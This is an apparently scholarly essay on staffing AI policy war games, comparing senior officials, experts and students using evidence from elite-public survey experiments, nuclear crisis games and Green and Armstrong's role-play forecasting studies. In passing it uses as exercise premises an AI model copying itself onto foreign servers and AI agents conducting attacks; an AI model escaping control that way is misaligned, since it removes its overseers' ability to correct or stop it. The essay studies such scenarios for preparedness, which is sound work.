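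Some organisers look for people who are still serving but a step or two below the top. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes an Arctic war game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played the allies and an AI played Russia. Attachés represent their armed forces abroad, so they know their governments' current positions and explain them as part of their job. But they would not make the decisions in a war, and they may be reluctant to depart from the official line.

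Students and junior staff can fill the remaining seats. Nguna (2026), in *Simulating U.S. grand strategy to train current and future policy leaders*, describes *Fractured Order*, a 2026 simulation of competition between the United States and China at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Undergraduates "filled key simulation roles alongside senior leaders". Faculty and researchers had already played several test rounds, which showed where the flow of information between teams caused confusion, so the senior players did not have to spend time finding those faults.

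Mixing senior players with undergraduates is sensible for training but more awkward for research, because the senior players' decisions are partly responses to what the undergraduates did. Nguna does not say which roles the students had, and he judged the event a success while the players' decisions were still being analysed. RAND's third Robot Insurgency run, which included nine junior analysts, has a similar weakness, though readers can at least see it from the published roster.

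A principal can also read about a game instead of playing in it. The State Department's office circulated short reports, and according to the letter in The Foreign Service Journal, some reached the secretary of state's floor. Colin Powell wrote in 2003 that several of the games had been exceptional. Reading a report takes minutes, but one of MIT's 1960 players saw that the insights were hard to pass on to anyone who had not taken part.

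### Exercises inside AI companies

Executives of AI companies have secrets of a different kind, such as what an unreleased model can do or how quickly the company could switch it off. They may not want to discuss these in front of a regulator or a competitor. The US Army held an AI exercise for technology companies at the Pentagon in April 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) says that participants had to identify existing AI capabilities that could help defend its networks at scale. This question mostly avoided the secrecy problem, because a company can answer it without revealing its research. A company also has a commercial reason to answer it well, but would have much less reason to volunteer how its next model might fail.

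Inside a company these obstacles largely disappear. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet or even power and water, followed by a public and political revolt against AI. They assumed that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would try to shut AI down quickly but would run into trouble, partly because so much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure.

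OpenAI told Curi that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. It did not confirm Curi's report that executives take part or that a public revolt is one of the scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not describe the format, so "gaming out" could mean a role-play in which someone acts as a Senate leader, or a planning meeting with no roles.

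If these are exercises in the full sense, the people deciding what the company does in the game would also decide it in reality, and they can use true facts about their models where an outside organiser has to invent them. Almost every public exercise lacks these advantages. But Curi mentions no outside players. A company's staff may be badly wrong about how Congress or an angry public would behave, and without outsiders nobody in the room would be well placed to correct them. Curi also writes that the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, and that executives want to shape the laws Washington will turn to after a disaster. Because the planning serves that interest, even a published account would need careful reading.

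### Seniority, repetition and publication

Few exercises manage to have very senior players, many runs and a detailed public record.

| Exercise | Players | Runs | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam games, 1964 | Serving principals | 2 | Outcome, in later accounts |
| MIT crisis game, 1960 | Eminent diplomats and scholars | 1 | Method and unsigned comments, but not the country |
| RAND in Europe | Senior officials | 3 | Findings for the three countries together |
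| Robot Insurgency | Officials and analysts | 4 | Findings without names, and a roster by seniority |
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly students and members of organisations | 43 | Facilitators' lessons and a list of games |
| OpenAI's in-house exercises | Company teams | Unknown | A spokesperson's statement |

These exercises had different purposes, and six rows are too few to establish a rule, but there are practical reasons to expect the pattern. There are few senior people, and a scenario can surprise each of them only once. Someone who has played Robot Insurgency knows that AI agents carried out the attack, so RAND cannot use that person in another run to learn how an unprepared official would react. Each repetition needs a new group of senior people, while a university course supplies new students every year.

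Senior players also make an exercise harder to publish. Other people are more interested in what a powerful player decided, and the player has more to lose if the decision becomes known. Removing names gives less protection when few people fit the description. If an organiser reported that "a former deputy secretary of the Treasury" had recommended a strike on a data centre, many readers in Washington could work out who it was.

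RAND's European sessions probably come closest to combining all three, with senior officials in three countries and published findings. The sessions had only two turns, and RAND didn't report which government's officials said what. These compromises are reasonable for finding out what worries officials, but the sessions are poorly suited to testing whether a particular policy would change their decisions, which would take many more groups.

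An organiser could instead run a scenario many times with people who are easy to recruit, and save the few available principals for one or two sessions at the end. The early runs would expose faults in the scenario and show how much results vary from group to group. How much the organiser could then conclude about a real crisis would depend on whether the principals decided differently from the earlier players.

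## Do experts play differently from other people?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, one of the four groups was all current and former officials and another was almost all analysts. That came close to a test of whether experts play differently, but Smith and colleagues did not set out to compare types of player, and one group of each kind would have shown little. Better evidence comes from experiments and war games about terrorism, nuclear war and foreign policy.

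### What expertise could change

Suppose the players learn that an AI company's newest model has copied itself onto servers abroad. A player who has worked in government may think of options that others miss, such as asking an ally to seize the servers. She may also know which agency would make the request and how long it would take. This knowledge doesn't determine how much risk she will accept, such as whether she would act on a single intelligence report to cut off servers that hospitals also use. Her experience may make her more confident, with or without good reason. If the other players know she was a deputy secretary, they may defer to her even about how the model works, which she may understand no better than they do.

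An organiser needs to know which of these influences is affecting players' choices, because a briefing sheet can tell students about options and procedures they don't know but can't give them an official's attitude to risk. But most experiments record only what people chose, and a single choice can reflect several of these influences. None of the experiments below separates deference from the others.

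### The same experiment on elites and the public

Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) collected experiments that researchers had run on both political elites and either the general public or another easily recruited sample. The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and the like. In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of a situation and measured how the change affected their responses. Kertzer then checked whether the size of that effect differed between the two groups.

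Elites and the public usually responded alike, or at least any difference was too small to detect. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, report that 39 of Kertzer's 162 comparisons between the two groups (24 per cent) showed a statistically significant difference. About eight would look significant by chance even if the groups always responded identically. After Kertzer corrected for this, 19 (12 per cent) remained significant.

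Kertzer's comparisons measure how people's choices shift when circumstances change, not what they would choose to begin with. Suppose 60 per cent of the public and 80 per cent of officials would shut down a dangerous AI system, and that news of a rival country's system lowers both figures by 10 points. Kertzer's method would show no difference between the groups, even though officials are 20 points more willing to shut the system down with or without the news. His result is therefore encouraging for alternative-conditions games, which work like A/B tests, but less useful for predicting what a real cabinet would decide.

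Another problem is that few of the changes in the experiments had a detectable effect on anyone. Guntermann and Lenz found that only 28 significantly affected the public's responses and only 30 significantly affected those of elites. If neither group noticed or cared about a change, their similar responses are not evidence about the effect of expertise. After dropping comparisons they considered unsuitable and pooling similar ones, Guntermann and Lenz found significant differences between elites and the public in 21 of 90 cases, or 23 per cent. The figure was 43 per cent for the 28 changes that had affected the public and 63 per cent for the 30 that had affected elites.

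Those last two figures are probably too high, because choosing the cases where elites clearly responded also favours cases where chance exaggerated their response, which makes the gap with the public look bigger. Still, the original 12 per cent is probably too low, because political science experiments tend to be too small to detect modest differences. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average study in the field has an 11 per cent chance of detecting the effect it is testing for. They conclude that Kertzer's result survives their checks but that researchers may have learned less from it than they hoped.

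Kertzer also compared existing opinions on foreign policy, using 1,504 matched questions from surveys of 5,741 foreign-policy leaders and 20,479 members of the American public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986, where 1 would mean that their support rose and fell in perfect step from question to question. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. As Peez describes the argument, "mundane" differences such as education, age and income largely explain the gap between elites and the public. Guntermann and Lenz found a similar correlation of 0.87, without adjusting for demographics, among people in the experiments who had seen the unaltered version of each situation.

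However, a high correlation does not rule out a constant gap. If support for every proposal were 20 points higher among officials than among the public, the correlation would still be perfect. Still, the adjustment suggests that an organiser who cannot get officials may do better with professionals of similar age and education than with undergraduates, even if the professionals have never worked in government.

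### Acting, bargaining and self-interest

Military officers were more likely than students to recommend action in an experiment reported in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World* (Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, 2006). The researchers gave a counterterrorism problem to a group of officers and then to students at a public university. More than 90 per cent of the officers recommended doing something, while more than a third of the students recommended doing nothing.

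Kertzer's collection includes this experiment, and the two findings are compatible, because officers can be much readier to act than students and still adjust just as much when the facts change. It is harder to say why the officers were readier to act. They may have known more about what the armed forces could do, been more willing to accept the risks of action, or had careers in which people expected them to produce a plan. They probably also differed from the students in age and in other ways unrelated to military expertise. The experiment measured only the choice, so it cannot separate these explanations. The difference between officers and students is a reason to be careful with a finding such as "the players preferred to wait for more evidence" if the players in an AI exercise were students.

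*The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making*, a 2013 review by Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor, is less reassuring than Kertzer's account. It concludes that highly experienced elites tend to be better at strategic bargaining than people with less relevant experience, and closer to the rational decision-makers of economic theory. But it also finds that elites are more prone to overconfidence, which makes their decisions worse.

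Much of the apparent conflict with Kertzer comes from differences between the tasks. Someone answering a survey question about sanctions has nobody to bargain with, so the answer cannot show skill at anticipating an opponent's next offer. An AI exercise can show that skill, for example when the American and Chinese teams negotiate limits on training new models. Students might respond to new intelligence much as officials would and still negotiate a worse deal. Overconfidence also needs to be measured separately, because two players can choose the same policy with very different degrees of certainty, and the overconfident one may not prepare a fallback.

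Holding political office seems to make little difference to people's willingness to entrench their own party's power. Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found the three groups about equally willing to do so when they had the chance. Committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening were the most willing. So in an exercise about whether a governing party would use a powerful AI to stay in office, it may matter more whether the players feel threatened by the other party than whether they have held office themselves.

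### Restraint in nuclear war games

War games last longer than surveys and usually involve group discussion, which makes them more like AI exercises. Nuclear war games are an especially useful comparison because their players also make decisions that almost nobody has had to make in reality.

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the declassified records of Cold War games in which senior US officials faced a possible nuclear war. The officials decided against launching nuclear attacks. They wanted to avoid retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that the historical answer to the question in Pauly's title has also been an almost unqualified no.

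Pauly looked at officials partly because research on the American public had cast doubt on whether there is any norm against using nuclear weapons. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, which announced a talk by Pauly, points out that the public does not decide whether to use them. Comparing the public surveys with the war games doesn't establish that officials are more restrained than ordinary people, because the task and the outcome differ as well as the sample. Some of the restraint may come from playing the game, since a player has to argue for a strike in front of colleagues, while a survey respondent may spend a few minutes deciding whether to approve of one.

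*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) lends some support to that explanation. It reports on a crisis game played by 580 people in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and a national laboratory, among other places. Just over half the players had at least 15 years' professional experience, and 18 per cent were students or at entry level. Only 16 per cent claimed technical or policy expertise in nuclear matters, so a team of five had, on average, less than one such player. Yet no team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, where a neighbour with nuclear weapons had taken over a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike, and only 9 per cent of teams used nuclear weapons.

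Many of these players were still senior, so the game does not show that students would be as restrained as Pauly's officials, but it does show how much the situation can matter. Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system, and told some that their own system was vulnerable to the same kind of attack. In the second scenario, nuclear weapons were used by 21 per cent of the teams with only the hacking tool, 11 per cent of those with both the tool and the vulnerability, and none of those without the tool. Since people of different seniority played under all four conditions, the conditions explain this difference better than the players' backgrounds do.

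In the early 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND played different games simulating a war between the superpowers, so the results don't isolate the effect of profession. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), by John Emery, attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. Mathematicians might have held back too if they had played it. RAND would have needed to run both games with both professions to find out.

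SIGNAL avoids that problem. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions designed the game for experiments. Three players lead fictional countries, two of which have nuclear weapons, through five rounds of trade, diplomacy and possible war. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that fixed rules decide every outcome, so no facilitator's judgement can influence the results. The researchers recruited national security and military staff, graduate students and undergraduates, and opened the online version to the public and to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their dataset has 447 online games and 32 played on a board.

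Researchers have mainly used this variety of players to study weapons. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, compared 210 games in which the nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons with 216 in which they also had smaller or more specialised ones. Nuclear use did not differ significantly between the two sets of games, either overall or within most demographic groups. This suggests the type of weapon made little difference to most kinds of player, but it does not show whether experts used nuclear weapons more or less often than other players. Letchford and colleagues recorded each player's expertise in national security but left its effect on behaviour to future work. In a lecture two years later, Reddie (2024) still listed "elite" versus "non-elite" play as a sampling issue.

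Even a direct comparison of experts and other players in SIGNAL would need careful interpretation. The game's designers avoided any resemblance to real countries, because early tests showed that even a superficial one changed how people played. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also prevents diplomats and generals from using most of what they know. An expert on China has no advantage in a war between Orange, Green and Purple. Even if experts and students played SIGNAL the same way, they might play very differently in a game about Taiwan.

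Some of the differences that did appear might have nothing to do with expertise, either. Letchford and colleagues saw players ignore the stated goals, provoke others for fun or use nuclear weapons at random. A colonel who has volunteered an afternoon is probably less likely to do that than an anonymous online player, and researchers could easily mistake the colonel's seriousness about the game for strategic restraint.

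### What Intelligence Rising's facilitators noticed

For AI exercises, the evidence is mostly facilitators' impressions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds in AI often focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance structures or markets. A technical player running a company might think of spending a turn on a new research programme, while a player from business might think of buying a competitor.

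Better-informed groups in these exercises tended to concentrate on the harder problems of AI races and coordination. Other groups might spend the first couple of turns on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, particularly in games played before ChatGPT, and turn to catastrophic risks only later. The delay matters because teams can take so few policy actions. A group that starts by asking how two rivals could verify a treaty has more time to discover why verification is difficult.

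Lack of procedural knowledge may also explain why government teams struggled to invent effective regulation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who observed this struggle, took it as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. US teams very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the federal government direct private companies' production for national defence. The facilitators suspect that the companies had become too powerful by that stage of the game, but the players, many of whom were still studying, may not have known the Act well enough to use it. A few games with officials who had worked with the Act would help to decide between these explanations.

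One decision seems to have been the same whatever the players knew. No team in the 43 games delayed deploying the most advanced kind of AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew about those concerns before they arrived. The facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game, so a failure to think of it doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the game's incentives to win outweighed what the players knew, or perhaps they accepted risks in a game that they would refuse in reality. Knowing about AI risk also doesn't give someone experience of stopping an expensive project when a rival is about to overtake it, and few of these players can have had any.

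### Why players' effects are hard to isolate

These are all impressions that the three facilitators pooled after as much as four years of games. They did not count how often technical players proposed a research project or time how long each group took to bring up treaties. Because people tend to notice what they expect to see, a facilitator who knows that a player is an engineer may also remember that player's technical proposals better than the others.

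A deeper problem is that groups differ in many ways at once. Later players knew more about AI, but by then AI had changed, the race between companies was constantly in the news, and the facilitators had more experience. A group in 2024 may have gone straight to AI races for any of these reasons. A group from an AI company differs from a student society in age, income and how well its members know one another, as well as in technical knowledge.

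The person running the game varied too. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the 43 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15; some games had more than one facilitator. Their doctorates are in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and management information systems, respectively. If one of them ran most of the games for technical groups, it would be hard to tell whether those groups focused on capabilities because of their own background or because of how the facilitator presented the world. Some games also took place online, where players tended to be less creative than in person.

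Even perfect records would not solve this with so few games. Facilitators filled in 17 record forms, about two for each type of group, rating the presence of eleven themes such as espionage and military threats. The dice alone could easily make two games with the same people turn out differently.

### A design that would do better

Organisers can't randomly assign government experience, so they have to compare people who already differ. They could recruit one pool of officials with at least ten years' experience and another of professionals outside government who are similar in age, education and income. Kertzer's survey results suggest that this matching matters. Each team would be drawn from one pool, and all teams would get the same AI crisis and the same time to respond.

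Schneider and colleagues' game is a good model for the rest. Its teams had no live opponent or adjudicator, so one team's result could not depend on another's moves or a facilitator's ruling. Each team filled in a response plan, choosing from 16 set actions and describing its strategy in its own words. An AI exercise needs the written description because a menu alone would hide differences in the options that players think of. Someone who does not know which pool a team came from should then count the distinct options and mark the procedural errors.

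Organisers cannot assign experience at random, but they could test the effect of knowledge by giving a randomly chosen half of the teams in each pool a sheet listing the government's legal powers, the agency that holds each one and how long it takes to use. If non-officials who receive the sheet make plans like the officials', the original gap probably came from knowledge of options and procedure. If officials are still more willing to shut down a data centre, the cause is more likely to be their attitude to risk or something else that a sheet cannot teach. Organisers could measure risk tolerance separately before the game, and overconfidence by asking players factual questions and how sure they are of each answer.

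Testing for deference would require mixed teams, each with one official and several non-officials. Each player would privately write down a recommendation before and after the discussion. In half the teams, chosen at random, the others would learn the official's former job title at the start. If players moved further towards the official's view when they knew the title, that would be deference to rank, since the officials in both sets of teams would be equally knowledgeable. In the other teams, the official would have to avoid mentioning the job, which some would find hard.

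The main obstacle is the number of players needed. Suppose 30 per cent of teams of officials would pause the training of a new AI model, compared with 60 per cent of other teams. An organiser would need about 42 teams from each pool to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual level of significance. With five people per team, that is 210 officials and 210 others, before adding any mixed teams. The calculation counts teams rather than people because teammates agree on a plan together, so their decisions are not independent.

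This would be difficult but not absurd. Schneider and colleagues recruited 580 players for a game of about three hours, though it took them two years, and Peez recruited 253 staff from the US executive branch for an experiment about the war in Ukraine. Having several teams play at once would help, because 84 runs played one at a time would occupy RAND's entire programme for more than a year and a half at the rate Girven reported.

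Without a live opponent, though, the experiment could not test bargaining, where Hafner-Burton and her colleagues saw some of the clearest advantages of experience. A second stage could have teams negotiate under fixed rules, but each result would then depend on two teams, and the organiser would need many more players. It may be better to leave bargaining untested than to try to test everything in one game and learn little about any of it.

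### Expertise in something nobody has done

It is also unclear who should count as an expert. No official or company has had to manage an AI that is better than people at nearly everything. People usually develop good judgement by making similar decisions many times and soon finding out whether they were right, which nobody can do with decisions about such an AI.

Experts in AI have a mixed record even on their own subject, so an AI researcher who assures the other players that something is ten years away may be wrong, even if no one else in the game knows more about AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which every forecast of AI capabilities due in 2024 or 2025 was too low, whether it came from specialists or professional forecasters. In 2019, Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress in the game faster than they thought likely, to shake players'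 assumptions, and later found that the faster pace was more accurate than their own estimates.

The officials in Pauly's games had no experience of nuclear war either. But they knew how their government worked, how its allies tended to react and what a president would have to explain to the public afterwards. Most of that knowledge would still be useful in an AI crisis because many of the same offices would handle it. An engineer's knowledge of how a company trains and monitors its models would also be useful, but for a shorter time because the methods change quickly.

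Organisers could therefore judge a player's expertise question by question. The group should usually accept a good lawyer's answer on whether the Defense Production Act covers a data centre. Whether China would believe an American promise to stop training is much less certain, and a former ambassador's opinion should count for more than a student's only if experience has made ambassadors better at predicting such things. In an exercise, however, the same senior person can answer both questions with equal confidence. The facilitator could ask everyone to write down a probability before the ambassador speaks, which would at least record any disagreement.

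## Can students predict what decision-makers will do?

Nobody can yet check whether a former ambassador would predict China's response to superhuman AI better than a student would. Predictions about ordinary conflicts are easier to check because we eventually learn whether, for example, workers went on strike or a company was sold. In studies by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, students who acted out a conflict were right about twice as often as experts who only thought about it. This is probably the best evidence for including ordinary players in an AI exercise.

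### One nurses' strike, played 22 times

Green and Armstrong call their method simulated interaction. People play the parties to a real conflict until they reach a decision, which the researcher uses as a forecast of the real one. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) applies the method to a nurses' strike. Management had offered the nurses a much smaller pay rise than it had already given intensive care nurses and junior doctors.

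Green first wrote a description of the dispute, including a government-appointed mediator. The real negotiators helped with the research, and one of them judged the description fair and accurate. Green later changed the names after someone refused to play a real person. In the other conflicts, the disguise was also meant to stop players from recognising the case and remembering how it ended.

Each group had five players: two managers, two union negotiators and the mediator. Players read their own role before the description of the situation, so they saw the facts from their character's point of view. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and began bargaining, while the mediators waited elsewhere. A group that had not settled after 30 minutes had to accept its mediator. At the end, each player marked which of three possible decisions the group had reached, or would have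 reached with more time.

The 110 players formed 22 groups, and 18 groups (82 per cent) arrived at the real outcome. Twenty of the groups were students, and 16 of those were right. The other two consisted of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. These two groups bargained for an hour and a half, while the students typically took an hour or less, and they still had no agreement when Green stopped them. Both then named the real outcome as the likely one, so Green counted them as correct, although they had given an opinion rather than reached a decision. Two experienced groups are far too few for a comparison, but their slower pace could matter in an exercise about an AI race, where the result may depend on how long each side holds out.

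### Eight conflicts and 105 role-plays

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the nurses' strike with seven other conflicts. Novices (mostly students) and 23 game theorists read the same descriptions and picked the most likely decision from the same lists, without acting anything out. Game theorists study mathematically how parties should act when each one's result depends on what the others do. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

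| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided novices | Game theorists | Role-players | Number of role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in for state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 | 14 |
| American football players' pay demand | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 | 10 |
| Appliance maker's offer to a supermarket chain | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 | 12 |
| Takeover bid for a US telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
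| British Steel's choice of new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 | 17 |
| New Zealand employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 | 10 |
| Iraq and Syria's dispute over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 | 10 |
| Nurses' strike | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 | 22 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 | 105 in total |

The novices made 354 forecasts and the game theorists made 101. Role-players were more accurate than both groups in all eight conflicts. If role-players and game theorists were equally accurate, the role-players would be more accurate in all eight only about once in 256 times.

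Few people expected this. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, business school alumni and police educators, how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 30 per cent for unaided novices, 40 for novices in role-plays and 50 for game theorists. These guesses were nearly right for the unaided novices but much too high for the game theorists.

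Game theorists know a lot about conflicts in general but may know nothing about nurses or steel, and Green found no sign that they had built formal models of these cases. Experts in the relevant fields would be a fairer comparison, but Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that they did little better, with about one in three of their unaided forecasts correct. Forecasters who systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones were right 45 per cent of the time, still much less often than the role-players.

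A single role-play was still wrong almost four times in ten. Green did much better by taking the most common decision among all the groups that played each conflict, which was right for seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' sit-in, where the government gave in completely and most groups chose that or something close to it. An organiser who plays an AI scenario only once can expect, at best, the accuracy of a single role-play.

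### Thinking about a role and playing it

Armstrong tested whether role-players do better simply because they have considered each side's interests. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for two of the conflicts and asked them to predict the outcome from the decision-makers' point of view. Their answers were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the roles.

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, repeated the test with nine conflicts. They asked people to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict its decision, which is what advisers often mean by putting yourself in the other side's shoes. Twenty-seven naval postgraduate students, whom the paper classes as experts, were right in 31 per cent of 101 forecasts. Second-year students of organisational behaviour were right in 33 per cent of 107. Guessing would have been right 28 per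 cent of the time, and groups of novices who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

*A matter of perspective*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, describes a similar finding by other researchers, who used a different task. In 25 experiments, 2,816 Americans and Israelis predicted other people's thoughts, feelings and preferences. Imagining the other person's viewpoint never made the predictions more accurate, and it seemed to make them worse.

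Armstrong explains this by describing a conflict as a chain of reactions. A forecaster has to guess the union's first reply, then management's answer, then the union's next reply, and the uncertainty grows at each step. In a role-play, players actually make offers and get annoyed by them. An organiser who asks ten China specialists what Beijing would do is therefore using a weaker method than role-play, however good the specialists are.

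### How closely players must resemble the people they play

In *Role Playing*, published in a forecasting handbook, Armstrong (2001) says that players should be "somewhat similar" to the people they represent. He writes that background, attitudes and objectives would all seem to matter, but that the little evidence available suggests casting is not critical. He therefore recommends using similar players if they cost little, and somewhat similar ones otherwise.

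He relies on three pieces of evidence. One is Philip Zimbardo's prison simulation, in which students played guards and inmates and the researchers described the results as realistic. This shows how absorbed students can become in a role, but not that real guards would have acted the same way. Another is a comparison from accounting research, which found considerable similarities in how students and non-students made decisions. The most relevant is Robert Mandel's 1977 review of political role-playing, which concluded that experts and novices produced similar results.

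Green ran a small test of role assignment in his own studies of the British Steel case, in which groups of ten students played managers deciding whether to buy one new plant, two or none. In eight groups, he asked for "natural leaders" to play the chairman and people good with numbers to play the finance director or chief planner. In the other nine, he assigned roles at random. Five groups of each kind made the same decision as the real managers.

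Green did, however, match students to roles in the nurses' dispute by asking whether they would tend to side with a union or with management. Those with no strong preference became mediators. An AI exercise could easily do the same by asking students what they think of AI companies before deciding who plays the chief executive.

Apart from the two groups of experienced negotiators, none of these studies had experienced people and students act out the same conflict. The studies therefore show that students who act out a conflict predict it better than experts who only think about it. Experts who acted it out might do better still, so an organiser choosing between students and officials needs a comparison in which both act it out.

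### Objections to the results

Almost all of this evidence comes from two collaborators, Green and Armstrong. Four of the six conflicts in Green's first paper, and their role-play results, came from Armstrong. Armstrong also told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers, and then assessed the paper in print. He discloses this in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), and suggests that someone who believes in game theory should repeat the study.

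Some reviewers complained that Green had too few participants. Armstrong replied that a survey of expert opinion needs only 5 to 20 experts, because each one draws on what they know of many people when predicting how others will behave, and Green had 21 game theorists. The choice of conflicts is a more serious worry. Armstrong had warned that researchers looking back at past events may pick the ones that surprised experts, which would make any alternative to expert judgement look good. To check, he compared the conflicts that unaided judges found easy with those they found hard, and found that role-playing reduced errors by about half in both.

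Yet the table does show signs of such a bias. In the three conflicts that came from Armstrong (the artists, the footballers and the appliance maker), novices did much worse than guessing, which would be expected if he had chosen stories with surprising endings. In Green's five, they did better than guessing. The role-players' average lead over novices was 44 percentage points in Armstrong's conflicts and 23 in Green's. Part of that drop was unavoidable because novices made fewer errors in Green's conflicts, and role-playing still removed about two fifths of those errors. The choice of conflicts probably explains some of the measured advantage of role-playing, but not all of it.

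Two commentaries, by Ido Erev and colleagues and by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better with other types of conflict. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that their concerns did not threaten his conclusion, and he later tested the suggestion. He looked for the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast, and added the pay grievance, the takeover and the dispute over the Euphrates. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for the role-players.

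Another difficulty is that some of the possible decisions on the lists may have been too vague. Green asked five people to rate how well each option matched what had really happened. In the nurses' strike, the pay grievance and the Euphrates dispute, most thought no option matched fully, and one called the "correct" option for the nurses "wishy-washy". Role-players scored well on all three. But without those conflicts, the role-players' average falls only to 53 per cent, while the game theorists' falls to 16, so vague options do not explain the gap.

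The football case is harder to settle. Armstrong used role-plays to predict a strike and published the prediction in a newspaper before the strike began, which makes it the most convincing forecast of the set. He reports that 60 per cent of the role-plays led to a strike, but Green's table lists the same 60 per cent as predicting a long strike, which is what happened. If Armstrong's figure includes strikes of any length, the game theorists did better, because 88 per cent of them expected a strike and disagreed only about its length.

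### From a pay dispute to an AI race

When Avin and colleagues introduced Intelligence Rising in 2020, they cited this research as evidence that role-playing forecasts better than unaided judgement "in certain situations". They also adopted Armstrong's view that role-playing suits conflicts in which people expect large changes. An AI race between the United States and China fits that description well, though it is very different from a nurses' strike in other ways.

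The biggest difference between Green's role-plays and an open-ended AI exercise is in what the players have to know. Green's students received an accurate description of the dispute and a list of three to six possible outcomes, so they only had to supply the reactions. Most of the expertise went into the description, which Green estimated would take an experienced person about 40 hours to prepare, whereas ten role-plays would cost the equivalent of about ten hours of an expert's time. In an open-ended AI exercise, players also have to think of the options, and the description is itself a guess because the events haven't happened yet.

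AI exercises also involve more parties. Armstrong considers role-playing most useful when two sides interact. As an example with many parties, he cites the mock conventions that Washington and Lee University has held since 1908 to predict whom the party out of office will nominate for president. For the 12 nominations that also had opinion polls, the conventions and the polls were each right eight times. The Montréal version of the AI 2027 exercise has at least six parties, though far fewer than a convention.

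At the other extreme, RAND's exercises include only one side. Armstrong studied a similar case, in which groups of seven played the board of the drug company Upjohn after regulators recommended withdrawing one of its products. Nobody played the regulators. Of 83 groups, 76 per cent chose to keep selling the drug and fight a ban, as Upjohn did, while 34 per cent of unaided forecasters predicted that decision. But in Green's first study, 84 per cent of game theorists also predicted it, and this was the only conflict in which they beat the role-players. Green later left the case out because the opposing parties never met. The result suggests that students playing a single committee can sometimes predict what a real one will do, though one case cannot show how often.

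Errors can also build up over several turns. Green's groups made one decision, while the early games of Avin and colleagues ran for four to eight turns and covered 4 to 16 years. If players had a 62 per cent chance of getting each turn's main decision right, and each turn depended on the one before, they would get four in a row right about 15 per cent of the time and eight in a row about 2 per cent. Taking the most common result across groups would not help much, because by the third turn two groups may be in different situations and facing different decisions.

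Avin and colleagues wanted role-play to turn up improbable events with large effects more than to predict the most likely future, and they told players to include some unlikely actions. This suits exploration but makes the resulting story a worse forecast. Green and Armstrong's accuracy figures are no evidence that students are good at finding surprises, because their players mostly chose from lists that researchers wrote after the conflict had ended.

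### Where students could still be useful

The research gives reasonable support to using students for the smaller task of predicting how a few parties will settle one well-described dispute. Suppose an AI company wants to release a model and a regulator wants three months of testing first. People who know the company and the law could write a page about the dispute and list the ways it might end, and students could then play the two sides.

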